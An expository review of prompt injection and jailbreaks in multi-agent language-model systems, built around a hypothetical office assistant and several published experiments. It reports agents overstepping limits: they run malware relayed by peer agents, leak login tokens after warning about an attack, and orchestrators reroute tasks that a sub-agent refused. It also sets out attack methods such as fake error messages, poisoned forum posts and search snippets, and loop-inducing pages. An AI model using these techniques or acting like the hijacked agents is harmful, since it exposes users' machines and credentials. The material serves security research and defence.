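# Jailbreaks and prompt injection across delegating language-model agents

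## How agents delegate work and where an attacker can enter

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on software built around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to make a model do something its safety training should make it refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone inserts an instruction that competes with those from the model's developer or user. Both began as problems of a single model answering a single person. They are harder to trace when several models share a job and work from each other's text, because an instruction that enters at one point can reach a model that can act on it.

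A language model on its own only turns text into more text. An *agent* is a language model that can take actions through tools and uses the results to choose its next step. A *tool* is any program the model can call, such as a web browser, a database or a mail account. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, divides this cycle into eight stages: the agent parses the request it receives, looks up relevant stored information, reasons about it, plans, picks an action, carries it out, reads the result and checks its own work. Simple agents skip some of these stages, and an agent may pick an action, carry it out and read the result many times within one plan.

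A model's *context* is everything it receives as input when it produces its next output: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier steps and the results its tools have returned. If a tool fetches a page from a stranger's website, the page goes into the same run of text as the user's request. Tool results typically carry no explicit mark of how far to trust them, as Chu notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

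### One job, from request to answer

A *multi-agent system* splits work among two or more agents, each with its own instructions and context. The *orchestrator* plans the job, assigns parts of it and combines the results. A *sub-agent* carries out one part and reports back. In *delegation*, one agent hands a task, and often permissions, to another.

A hypothetical office assistant has an orchestrator and four sub-agents: a file and web reader, a database agent, a code runner and a mail agent. A purchasing manager asks it whether three new supplier quotes in the shared folder are lower than what the company paid last year, and tells it to send the answer to the finance team.

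The orchestrator turns this into a plan. It requests the prices and delivery terms from the reader, which opens the three files, one of which a supplier sent as an email attachment, and checks a figure on that supplier's website. The reader then returns a paragraph or two of text, which goes into the orchestrator's context. The database agent queries last year's purchases and returns the rows. The code runner writes and runs a short script to compare the two sets of figures, and reports the difference. The orchestrator drafts a summary, the mail agent sends it to finance, and the manager gets a final answer saying that two of the quotes are cheaper and the message has gone out. The orchestrator never opened the quotes, so its only information about them is what the reader wrote.

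*Magentic-One* (Fourney et al., 2024) describes a similar system, with an orchestrator, a web-browsing agent, a file-previewing agent, a coding agent and a terminal that runs the code. The browsing agent relies partly on annotated screenshots, so outside content can reach it as images as well as text.

In the office assistant, outside text enters and actions leave at these points:

| Agent | What comes in | What goes out |
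|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request; every sub-agent's report | Tasks for sub-agents; the final answer |
| File and web reader | Web pages, shared files, attachments, images | Page requests, clicks, downloads |
| Database agent | Stored records, including fields that customers or suppliers filled in | Queries and, if it has the permission, changes to records |
| Code runner | Code and data from other agents; error messages | Running programs, changed files, network connections |
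| Mail agent | Incoming messages and their attachments | Outgoing messages |

Shahriar and colleagues use *entry point* for a channel through which an attacker can reach an agent, and *attack surface* for the whole set. Memory adds an entry point if the assistant keeps notes between sessions. Chu describes how a document the assistant reads today can corrupt those notes and influence an unrelated job weeks later. According to Shahriar and colleagues, existing benchmarks concentrate on user queries and tool responses and largely neglect what agents send each other.

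*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of information on that channel. *Data* is the content itself, such as the price in the third quote. *Metadata* is the operational messages about it, such as status reports, progress notes and error messages, including a note that the third quote would not open. An orchestrator picks its next step largely from the metadata, so a false error message can do more harm than a false price. *Control-flow hijacking* means using hostile content to change which agent acts next and what it is told to do.

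### Who passes work to whom

Triedman and colleagues model a multi-agent system as a directed graph, with agents as nodes and the channels between them as edges. Common arrangements differ in which channels exist and in what chooses the next agent.

In a *fixed order*, or round robin, the developer sets the sequence of agents in advance. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a pipeline of this kind with four roles. A supervisor, which is ordinary software with no model, passes each task to a researcher that retrieves documents, then to a validator that approves or rejects the task, then to an executor that can change real records. Hostile text in a fixed-order pipeline cannot change which agent runs next, but it can change what that agent reads.

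A *central orchestrator* chooses the next agent at each step, based on the reports so far. The office assistant works this way. If a file will not open, the orchestrator can try another route. This adaptability is the reason to use an orchestrator, but it also lets the text of a report steer the system.

Magentic-One adds a *task ledger*, a running record outside the conversation that keeps the team on its task. According to *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), the system counts consecutive rounds without progress, and when it detects a failure, the orchestrator reflects on what went wrong, writes a new plan and tries again. *SentinelAgent* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, describes the ledger as persistent memory that every agent can access. A false entry could remain there after the report that introduced it is gone.

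A *peer-to-peer* arrangement has no central agent. Any agent can hand work to any other, so five agents can have ten links between them, compared with four if one of them were the hub. The Agent Network Protocol is an attempt to standardize this arrangement. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent using the protocol is meant to search for others, read their descriptions of what they can do, authenticate itself and send its request. No single agent has to see all the traffic, so it is hard to say where to put a check on the whole job.

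Triedman and colleagues' attack succeeded against three of these four layouts, including the fixed order. They did not test the fourth, peer-to-peer. In all three layouts they tested, every agent could see part of the others' past reasoning and actions.

Two standards carry much of this traffic. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, carries requests from an application to servers that offer tools, data and ready-made prompts, and returns the results. Under *Architecture* (2026), part of the current MCP specification, the host application keeps the full conversation and each server receives only the context it needs. *Agent2Agent* (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, carries a task from one agent to another, along with messages about it, and returns the finished product. The sender sees a card describing the other agent, a task number and the task's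 successive states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026).

Both standards bring in outside text before any work starts. An MCP server describes its own tools, and Chu lists the danger that a malicious server can hide instructions in those descriptions. An A2A agent publishes its own card, and a routing agent reads the skills on that card when deciding where to send a task.

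### Three positions for an attacker

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, someone using the office assistant might want a convincing scam message to send to colleagues and look for wording the model won't refuse. This attacker sees each answer and can reword the request and try again. *Direct prompt injection* also comes from someone typing to the system, but it targets the developer's instructions. For example, a visitor might persuade a shop's help bot to reveal its private instructions, which need not require bypassing the model's safety training.

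In *indirect prompt injection* the user is the victim. The attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that an agent will later read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. For the office assistant, the hidden line could be in a supplier's quote. The purchasing manager has asked for nothing improper, and every agent in the system may be working as its developer intended. Triedman and colleagues assume in their experiments that the agents are benign and that the adversary controls only some of the content the agents come across.

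In the third case, the attacker already controls one agent. The attacker can gain that control by tampering with a model or software package, or the agent may have belonged to someone else from the start, as a remote agent reached over A2A does. Safin and colleagues simulated this case by replacing their validator with a routine that forged approvals and never called a language model, so no text had to persuade it. They then tested whether the next agent, the executor, would act on the forged approvals. With no further check in place, it did so every time. When the executor also had to confirm permission independently, no unsafe action went through, even though the validator was still compromised.

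The usual measure, the *attack success rate*, is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, under the study's own definition of success. It needs careful interpretation because it depends on which goal is chosen. In those runs, the rate for the protected version of the pipeline is 100% if the goal is to bypass the validator's review, which the forged approvals did by construction, and 0% if the goal is to make an unauthorised change to the records.

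The three positions also differ in how much the system should trust the attacker's words. Chu sets out the usual ranking for conflicting instructions, in which the developer's should prevail over those of the operator (the business running the system), the operator's over the user's, and the user's over anything from the environment, meaning whatever the tools return. Peer agents do not fit neatly into this ranking, and Chu gives them trust according to their role. A report from the reader is therefore hard to rank, because it comes from a peer agent with a recognised role but its contents come from a supplier's PDF.

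### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this difficulty its standard name and described a case from the 1970s. A company called Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics. To let it save these statistics, Hardy and his colleagues gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

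The compiler had the right to write to the billing records and used it on behalf of a customer who did not. A program is a *confused deputy* when someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority to do what they have no authority to do themselves. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the customer's, with no way to state which it was using for each file. He argued that a list of forbidden file names would not have worked, because some people had good reason to write into the directory that held the records and the set of sensitive files kept changing. His remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A customer would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, so a customer without a token for the billing records could not make the compiler write to them.

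The office assistant's mail agent is in the same position as the compiler. It can send mail from the company's account, which the supplier cannot do. The reader agent summarises the supplier's file, the orchestrator relies on that summary, and the mail agent takes its tasks from the orchestrator. If a request in the file is passed along at each step, the mail agent receives it as an ordinary task from a trusted source.

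David C argues that language models make the old problem worse because they have no boundary between instructions and data. With a parameterised query, a database never treats what a visitor typed into a form as a command. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one, so the developer's order and the supplier's order are both just tokens in that sequence. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to favour real instructions or by marking off outside material, but he sees these measures as adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed the database version. This is a forecast, but nothing in how current models take in text counts against it.

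Hardy's remedy, capabilities, only partly solves the problem for agents. His compiler was correct code that had no way to specify whose authority it was using. An agent, however, chooses what to write and whom to send it to based on text that mixes instructions with untrusted content. Capabilities would still limit the damage. A mail agent that holds a token only for the finance team's address cannot write to anyone else, whatever it has read. But it could still send finance a summary biased by the supplier's text.

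David C relays a blunter rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text, its privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text. If this restriction follows the text from the reader to the orchestrator and then to the mail agent, the assistant is no longer allowed to send mail once it opens the supplier's attachment, even though the manager asked it to.

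## How a sub-agent's report can redirect the whole system

A hostile line in the supplier's quote can do worse than slant the office assistant's summary. If the line passes for an error message, it can change what the assistant does next, even when the agent that acts on it never opened the file. Triedman and colleagues tested this kind of control-flow hijacking in 2025 and got multi-agent systems to run malicious code on the user's device.

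### From a hostile file to a new plan

The purchasing manager's request is harmless, and the orchestrator correctly starts by sending the reader to open the quotes. One of them contains no prices, only text that looks like a software error message and names a supposed fix, such as running a program that came with the file. The reader cannot run programs, and nothing in the file asks it to. It does its job and reports that the quote would not open and that the error message gives a fix.

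The orchestrator now has an unfinished task and a report that explains how to finish it. It has no copy of the file, so it cannot tell that the "error" was the supplier's text and not a message from one of its tools. It assigns the fix to the code runner, which runs the program because all its tasks come from the orchestrator and it has no reason to treat this one differently.

Triedman and colleagues describe a run as a trace of actions. In plain notation, with each agent's instruction in brackets, the manager wanted this trace:

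reader(open the quotes) → database agent(fetch last year's prices) → code runner(compare the figures) → mail agent(write to finance)

The hostile file produces a different one:

reader(open the quotes) → code runner(apply the fix)

The orchestrator adds one action at a time. If q is the user's request and r1 to rk are the reports so far, then

next action = plan(q, r1, …, rk)

The attacker supplies only part of one report and cannot change q or the planning procedure, and every agent in the system is honest. But the next action depends on that report, and later reports depend on that action, so one false message early in a job can redirect everything that follows.

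A false price is data, so it would spoil only the comparison and leave the trace as the manager intended. A false error cannot change the sequence in a fixed-order pipeline either, but an altered instruction inside the brackets is enough for the attack to succeed if the sequence already includes an agent that runs code.

The request reaches the code runner in the orchestrator's words, with no sign that the supplier wrote it. A filter that searches the code runner's input for suspicious outside text may find none. The code runner becomes a confused deputy because the outside content has passed through a trusted report.

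### What the 2025 experiments measured

Triedman and colleagues attacked systems built with three multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, and ran AutoGen with three different orchestrators. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, all released in 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often the same attack would work today. Each test combined one of two user queries with one of three templates for the false error, and the researchers ran every variant ten times. A single run changes a variant's rate by ten percentage points, so only the averages deserve much weight.

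Those averages run from 45% to 64% across the frameworks and orchestrators, but some do not match the underlying results. In the second version of the paper, the printed averages for an attack through a web redirect are 58%, 64% and 58% for the three AutoGen orchestrators, but the results for the individual models average 67%, 70% and 77%. The averages for this attack and for the one through a local file were most likely swapped. MetaGPT's printed average of 45% should be 48.5%. These errors do not change the main finding that the hijack worked in roughly half the runs or more, but the redirect attack was probably stronger than its printed averages indicate.

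Older templates for indirect prompt injection had a success rate near zero in the same systems. They instruct the agent that reads them to drop its task and take up the attacker's. A model can learn to resist such instructions, and a file reader that cannot run code could not carry them out even if it tried. The false error only requires the reader to report it accurately. Triedman and colleagues also tested a direct request for the harmful action as a baseline, and they conclude that hijacking can succeed even when the individual agents resist injection and refuse to do harm.

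The near-zero figure applies only to those templates, not to injection in general. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for attacking agents in simulated workplaces, reports indirect injection success rates of 66.2% for GPT-5.2 and 58.1% for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's agent framework, 56.3% for Gemini 3 Pro in Google's, and 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's. One of the most effective attacks changed the recipient of an email, a small edit to a task the agent was already doing. Newer models can therefore be much easier to inject than the 2025 baseline suggests, and their success rates differ by up to a factor of seven.

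### Why one agent's refusal does not end the job

In some of Triedman and colleagues' runs, one agent refused or warned about the content, and the system went on anyway. This follows from how an orchestrator normally works. In the formula above, a refusal is just another report. The orchestrator receives it as a few sentences of text, through the same channel and in the same form as a note that a page has timed out.

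Developers build orchestrators, including Magentic-One's, to get past failures. When a sub-agent refuses a task, the orchestrator can reword the task or give it to a different agent, which is what its developers would want if a page had timed out. To treat the two cases differently, the orchestrator has to infer from the wording of the report that a timeout is a fault and a refusal is a reason to stop, and nothing in the system's structure forces it to make that distinction.

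Refusal works better in a chatbot because the model that refuses is also the one that would have produced the harmful answer. In the office assistant, the reader can refuse, but a separate agent, the code runner, would take the harmful action. The reader can decline to pass on a suspicious fix, but it cannot take away the code runner's tools. If it explains its refusal by describing the instructions in the file, it also passes those instructions to the orchestrator.

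Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, found a small example of the same persistence in newer models. One of their tests sent agents to a fake Amazon login page at a non-Amazon web address. The final answer mentioned the mismatch in only five of 288 runs, and in three of those five the password leaked anyway. The system looked for a saved login for the page's actual address, found none, then searched under Amazon's name and submitted what it found. It should have stopped when it noticed the mismatch, but it treated the missing password as a problem to solve. The sample is tiny, and the five include single-agent runs, so this behavior does not require an orchestrator.

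### What has been retested on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 2025 experiments on models from 2025 or 2026 with the same false errors and orchestrators. The security firm Trail of Bits took up the attack in July 2025 with *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, which announced a set of demonstrations. These show that a hijack can happen, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

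Malla and Siby come closest to a new measurement. They compared a single agent with a team built in CrewAI, keeping the task, tools and browser the same, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their attacker controls only web content.

In a test called Header Heist, the user asks for a product and adds that, if anything goes wrong, the system should search support forums for a known fix and apply it. The checkout page then returns a session error. The attacker has posted a supposed fix on a forum, with instructions to save the shop's current session data to a file and upload it to a validation service that the attacker runs. The data include the tokens that prove the user is logged in.

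In the team version, the shopping agent hands the error to a researcher, which finds the post. The researcher asks a file agent to save the data and then, in a separate task, to upload the file. The file agent saved those tokens, but it lost that context when it returned control to the researcher, so the second task looks like a routine upload of a configuration file. This is a very pure form of laundering, because even the agent that handled the secret no longer has the information it would need to object.

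Malla and Siby ran each combination of model and architecture 36 times, 12 with ordinary instructions, 12 with added security warnings and 12 with CrewAI's optional reasoning step. The tokens reached the attacker in these shares of runs:

| Model | One agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |

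The difference is most striking for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which leaked the tokens in two of 36 runs alone and in 21 as a team. Security warnings reduced the team's rate to zero, so all 21 leaks came from the 24 runs without them, a rate of 88%. The gap for GPT-5.4 is only three runs, too few to mean much.

GPT-5.2 seems safer in a team but, judging by the logs, this is mostly because the agents make mistakes. Of the 26 failed attacks that Malla and Siby examined in the GPT teams, 22 failed because an agent wrongly decided that the system lacked a tool it needed. In other runs, a sub-agent summarised the forum post without reading its body, so the attacker's instructions never entered the system. The same errors would have made legitimate tasks fail too, and a more competent team would presumably leak more.

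Warnings did not reliably prevent the leak either. Across both architectures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the user about a suspected attack in 94% of its runs and leaked the tokens in 32%, so it did both in at least a quarter of them. Malla and Siby took the warning from the system's final answer, and by then the file could already be on the attacker's server. A late warning still helps the user, who can cancel the stolen session. The GPT models mostly gave no warning at all.

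The added security instructions, which included an order to ignore directives in outside web content, reduced the leak rate to zero for three of the four single agents but only one of the four teams. Malla and Siby suggest that a single agent sees enough of the job to avoid the malicious page, while a team member sees only a fragment. CrewAI's reasoning step did not help. With it, the GPT-5.2 team's leak rate rose from 33% to 75%, and in some logs the extra planning strengthened the agents' belief that the attacker's task was a real requirement.

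Header Heist is hard to read as a replication of the attack by Triedman and colleagues. The user told the system to apply strangers' advice, which gave the attacker a large advantage. The error was real and only the suggested fix was false, whereas Triedman and colleagues faked the error. The outcome was also different, since the attacker stole tokens rather than running code. Still, the attack takes the same route, from outside text through one agent's report to another agent's action, and it worked on the newest models available to Malla and Siby from either company at the time of testing.

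The Telephone Loop attack targets only the order in which agents call each other. A shopping agent visits a review site that asks for its role and demands that a second agent verify it. The second agent opens another page, which tells it to delegate a survey back to the first. The first agent is still waiting for the second to finish, so when it delegates again, CrewAI cannot resolve the call and the run crashes. The attack doesn't work on a single agent because it has no other agent to delegate to. With ordinary instructions, the loop crashed 100% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83% with GPT-5.2 and 58% with GPT-5.4. It never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually identified the verification demand as suspicious. But without the security instructions, even that model gave the first site its role every time, and an attacker could use that information in a less obvious second step.

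The newer tests support the general claim that web content can redirect a team of honest agents. They do not show how often the original false errors would now lead to code execution, or whether Magentic-One's ledger or MetaGPT would resist them better with current models.

### Poisoned sources in deep-research agents

Triedman and Shmatikov, two of the researchers behind the 2025 experiments, have since turned to deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker edits a page that such a system already tends to read, to make the report recommend a product or service of their choice. In the terms of the earlier experiments, this is an attack on data, because the planted text only has to read like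 another opinion on Reddit and contains no instructions or imitation errors.

An attacker cannot know in advance which searches the system will run, but Zhang and colleagues found that this matters less than one would expect, because different searches keep returning the same pages. They gave three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions grouped into 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and in at least ten of the 11 groups, some of these pages appeared for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 differently worded product comparisons.

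For the attack itself, they intercepted the search results on the way to the agents and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business, so no false text went onto the live web. In one example, Co-STORM recommended a restaurant near Austin that does not exist and cited the altered Reddit page as its source. Their measure separates two hurdles. The altered page has to come back from a search, and the system then has to use it:

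share of reports that name the fake = share of runs that receive the altered text × share of those runs that name it

With one altered page per topic, the results were:

| System | Runs that received the text | Reports that named the fake | Share naming it after receiving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

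Between 22% and 37% of all reports named the attacker's fake content. The paper's abstract says 38% to 51% of reports cited it, but the detailed results show that this range covers only the cases where the attacker's text had arrived.

Co-STORM stores every search snippet it receives in a shared knowledge base, so the planted text entered whenever a search returned the page. OmniThink resisted best because it keeps only the passages closest in meaning to the section it is writing. Zhang and colleagues diluted the planted text by putting about 130 words of it at the end of full Reddit threads. It then made up at most 4% of what the systems retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the runs that received it still named the fake.

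The topic made a large difference. STORM never named the invented investment when answering cryptocurrency questions, but it named the invented alternative to a roadside-assistance club every time it received the text. After moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported real attempts at this kind of manipulation, the researchers tested 460 questions about poorly studied supplements. In 10% of its reports, Co-STORM recommended a compound that does not exist.

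All three attacked systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a model also used in the 2025 experiments, so the 2026 study's attack rates are not evidence about current models. Fully testing OpenAI's and Google's commercial products would have required publishing false claims on the web, so Zhang and colleagues only counted how often those products cited user-written sites. Such sites made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (three citations across 176 reports). OpenAI's product may be much less exposed to this attack, or it may read such pages without citing them.

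The defences Zhang and colleagues tried are not very promising. The planted text was slightly more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter for odd-looking language would remove the wrong posts. Comparing reports did not help either, because a poisoned report differed less from its clean version than clean reports on the same topic differed from each other. Blocking eight user-content sites does stop this attack on those sites, but they say it makes the reports worse. The reports' score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They argue that the scale misses what first-hand accounts add, which is plausible, but for now their claim that blocking makes reports worse depends more on that argument than on the measured drop.

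A planted opinion may also influence the system's plan. *FORGE* (2026), another study of deep-research agents, argues that a single hostile document found early can steer later searches, which then bring in more poisoned evidence. In such a system, each round's findings help determine what the next round looks for, so an attacker can redirect the work without faking an error.

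## Why an agent may obey another agent when it would refuse a user

The code runner in the office assistant runs the supplier's program because the task comes from the orchestrator. This may happen because language models check requests from other agents less strictly than requests from people. If so, a model that refuses a harmful command from a user may carry out the same command when another agent passes it on, and safety training based on conversations with people would do little to protect a team of agents.

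Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, sent malicious commands to 18 models by three routes. They report that 94.4% of the models were vulnerable to direct injection, 83.3% to a poisoned document store and 100% to a request from a peer agent. They conclude that models apply different security policies depending on where an instruction comes from rather than what it asks for. Their detailed results support this somewhat, but less than the 100% figure suggests.

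### One command, three routes

Every attack relied on an agent that could run terminal commands. The malicious command unpacked a program and started it in the background, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Lupinacci and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the malware ran, not if the model merely agreed to help.

In direct injection, the agent received the hostile text as the user's message. In the document-store attack, the attacker hid the hostile text in one of a collection of documents, which the agent searched to answer an innocent user's question (retrieval-augmented generation). The peer attack also used a poisoned document, but one agent read it and called another agent, which had access to the terminal.

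On each route, every model faced six prompts, with at most three runs of each. The prompts combined three versions of the command with two pieces of persuasive text, one stressing urgency and the other making the command a precondition for any answer. A single success was enough to class a model as vulnerable. The 100% therefore means that every model ran the malware at least once, not that the attack always worked. This way of counting pushes results towards the ceiling. If each prompt worked independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in six would be

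1 − (1 − p)⁶

which is already 88% when p is 30%.

Only three models responded differently depending on the route of attack. Llama 4 resisted direct injection and the document store attack but ran the malware when the request came from a peer agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document store attack. The other 15 models failed to resist any of the three. Of the 18 models, only Llama 4 fits the claim literally, because it always refused the user but sometimes obeyed another agent.

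Across all models, the malware ran for 80 of 108 prompts (74%) by direct injection, 63 (58%) through the document store and 88 (81%) through a peer. The peer route's whole advantage over direct injection comes from the four models that resisted direct injection best: Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together they ran the malware for 6 of 24 direct prompts and 18 of 24 peer prompts. Choosing these models for their low direct-injection counts exaggerates the increase, but a threefold increase is probably more than luck. The other 14 models ran it for 74 of 84 direct prompts and 70 of 84 peer prompts, so they had little resistance for a peer to overcome.

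All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates do not describe the systems companies are releasing now.

### Why the figures rose after the first version

The first version of the paper, also from 2025, covered 17 models and reported rates of 41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4% for the same three routes. Lupinacci and colleagues later dropped Llama 3 8B and added GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that change is too small to explain why the rate for direct injection more than doubled.

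The main cause was the number of prompts. The first version used only one, which combined the urgency text with a disguised form of the command. When Lupinacci and colleagues later tried all six, this turned out to be the combination that misled the fewest models. Looking at that prompt alone in the new results brings back most of the old pattern:

| Results | Direct injection | Document store | Peer agent |
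|---|---|---|---|
| First version: 17 models, one prompt | 41.2% | 52.9% | 82.4% |
| Current version: 18 models, the same prompt only | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| Current version: average over six prompts | 74% | 58% | 81% |
| Current version: at least one success in six | 94.4% | 83.3% | 100% |

With that prompt, eight of the nine models that refused the direct request ran the malware for a peer agent. The paper's first version reported a similar result, eight out of ten. The effect therefore persisted in the revised paper, but it depends heavily on the choice of prompt.

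The first version's direct test also made refusal more likely. It gave the model the text of the infected document, asked whether any of it looked malicious and told the model to run it only if it seemed safe. An agent that receives a task from another agent gets no such warning. A smaller problem is that the 41.2% may be wrong. One table in the first version lists Llama 3 8B as having run the malware after a direct request, but another lists it as having resisted. If it resisted, the rate was 35%.

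### Is it the sender or the setting?

The routes that Lupinacci and colleagues compare differ in what the agent with the terminal reads, as well as in trust between peers. Their agents' matching internal structure therefore does not isolate trust as the only relevant factor, although they say it does.

In direct injection, an agent reads the command together with persuasive text, which is itself a warning sign. When another agent relays the command, the receiving agent sees only the command. A model might well accept a plain technical instruction after refusing the same instruction wrapped in demands to act at once.

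The agents also had different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). On the direct route, the agent was told that user requests could contain text, explanations or commands. On the peer route, the second agent was told that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. All the prompts included an instruction to do tasks securely, but only the second agent on the peer route had the job of serving other agents. Perhaps it would be just as obedient to a human if it were told that humans would call on it in the same way.

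The second agent may also obey because it lacks context. It sees neither the user's question nor the poisoned document, so it cannot notice that a question about a document has turned into an order to install software. The model would lack the same context if a person pasted only the command into a new conversation.

Comparing the two persuasive texts gives a rough check on these explanations. With the urgency text, the peer route succeeded 49 out of 54 times and direct injection 33 out of 54. With the precondition text, the counts were 39 and 47. If models simply trusted peers more than users, the peer route should have succeeded more often with both texts. The second agent never receives either text, so the wording can affect the peer route only through the agent that reads the document. The published results do not show which of the two agents stopped a failed attack.

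Another test suggests that agents do not trust their peers unconditionally. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three models a tool that could only check whether a network address responds, and attached the malicious command to the address. Direct injection and injection through the document store still worked on all three models, but the peer attack failed every time. The second agent passed on only the address, which was all the tool required, whereas an agent that trusted its peer unconditionally would have passed on the whole string. When the tool was instead a file-search program that can itself run other commands, the peer attack worked on all three models.

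Lupinacci and colleagues sum this up as "capability implies permission", meaning that agents run a command because they have a tool that can run it. That seems a better explanation than trust in the sender. It also fits the direct-injection results, which can be explained without such trust. Models ran the command in 80 cases, despite labelling it malicious in 11 of them.

To separate the causes, an experiment would have to keep the model, system prompt, tools, context and exact wording fixed and change only the stated sender:

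effect of identity = P(runs the command | sender is a peer) − P(runs the command | sender is a user)

The experiment could then vary the role in the system prompt, the surrounding text and the access to the original request, one at a time. With two settings for each of these and for the sender, the full design has 16 conditions. It would also need harmless commands, because an agent that refuses everything another agent asks is useless. The experiments on weaker readers in the next section include part of this control by comparing identical content sent as a tool result and as a peer message.

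In the experiments in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), one agent asks for help from another that holds sensitive information, and the researchers set the level of trust between them with a coefficient, τ. Across 1,488 interaction chains, risk increased with trust. This is evidence that trust can make an agent less careful, but not that agents trust each other by default or more than they trust people.

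Older evidence points the other way. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) had models play a game in which one player decides how much money to send to another. Most models sent more when they believed the other player was human. Sending money in a game is very different from running a command, and the models are now outdated, but the result counts against a general preference for other agents. Success rates for attacks between agents also vary widely across studies. In a later test of 14 attack vectors, discussed with the other success rates below, inter-agent attacks had a 31% success rate.

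The evidence so far supports only the claim that some models that mostly refuse a suspicious command from a user will run it when it arrives as a plain task from another agent. It is still unknown how much of this difference comes from the word "agent".

### Whose instructions are supposed to count

Even if identity had no effect of its own, a model would need some rule for messages from other agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow.

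OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Under the October edition (OpenAI, 2025), a model should obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that requires a refusal or a safer, partial answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the core of the document as a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an essay on an earlier 2025 edition, gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data at the bottom. Platform rules are OpenAI's own, and guidelines are defaults that developers and users can change. Within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and after that later instructions override earlier ones.

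A model should ignore instructions in untrusted data by default. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the spec's first edition, from 2024, counted quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data, and models were to treat any instructions inside them as information. If the office assistant's reader returns its report as a tool output, a suggested fix in that report has no authority over the orchestrator.

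This order has no separate level for other agents, so the authority of an orchestrator's message to the code runner depends on where the developer's software puts it. If the software puts it in the place of a user's message, it gets a user's authority. A model that obeys it is then not making an exception for a peer, because the peer has the same rank as a user.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everything else in a conversation. The principals are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers that build on Claude) and users. Operators and users are defined by their role, whatever kind of entity they are, so a Claude model that directs sub-agents is an operator or user, or both, for each of them. What the sub-agents send back is only a "conversational input", like a search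 result or a shared document, and Claude should treat instructions inside it as information to consider.

Authority in this scheme runs only downwards. An agent outside the chain, such as one negotiating for somebody else, has no authority over Claude, and Claude can treat it with suspicion if it behaves with ill intent. Anthropic also wants Claude to apply the same values and judgment to other AI systems as to humans in the same roles. By that standard, Claude should refuse an orchestrator that asks for malware, as it would refuse a human user. The two Claude models in the malware experiments were released before this document, so their results cannot show how well training on it works. Anthropic says that training is imperfect and that it will probably need to give more detailed guidance on multi-agent work.

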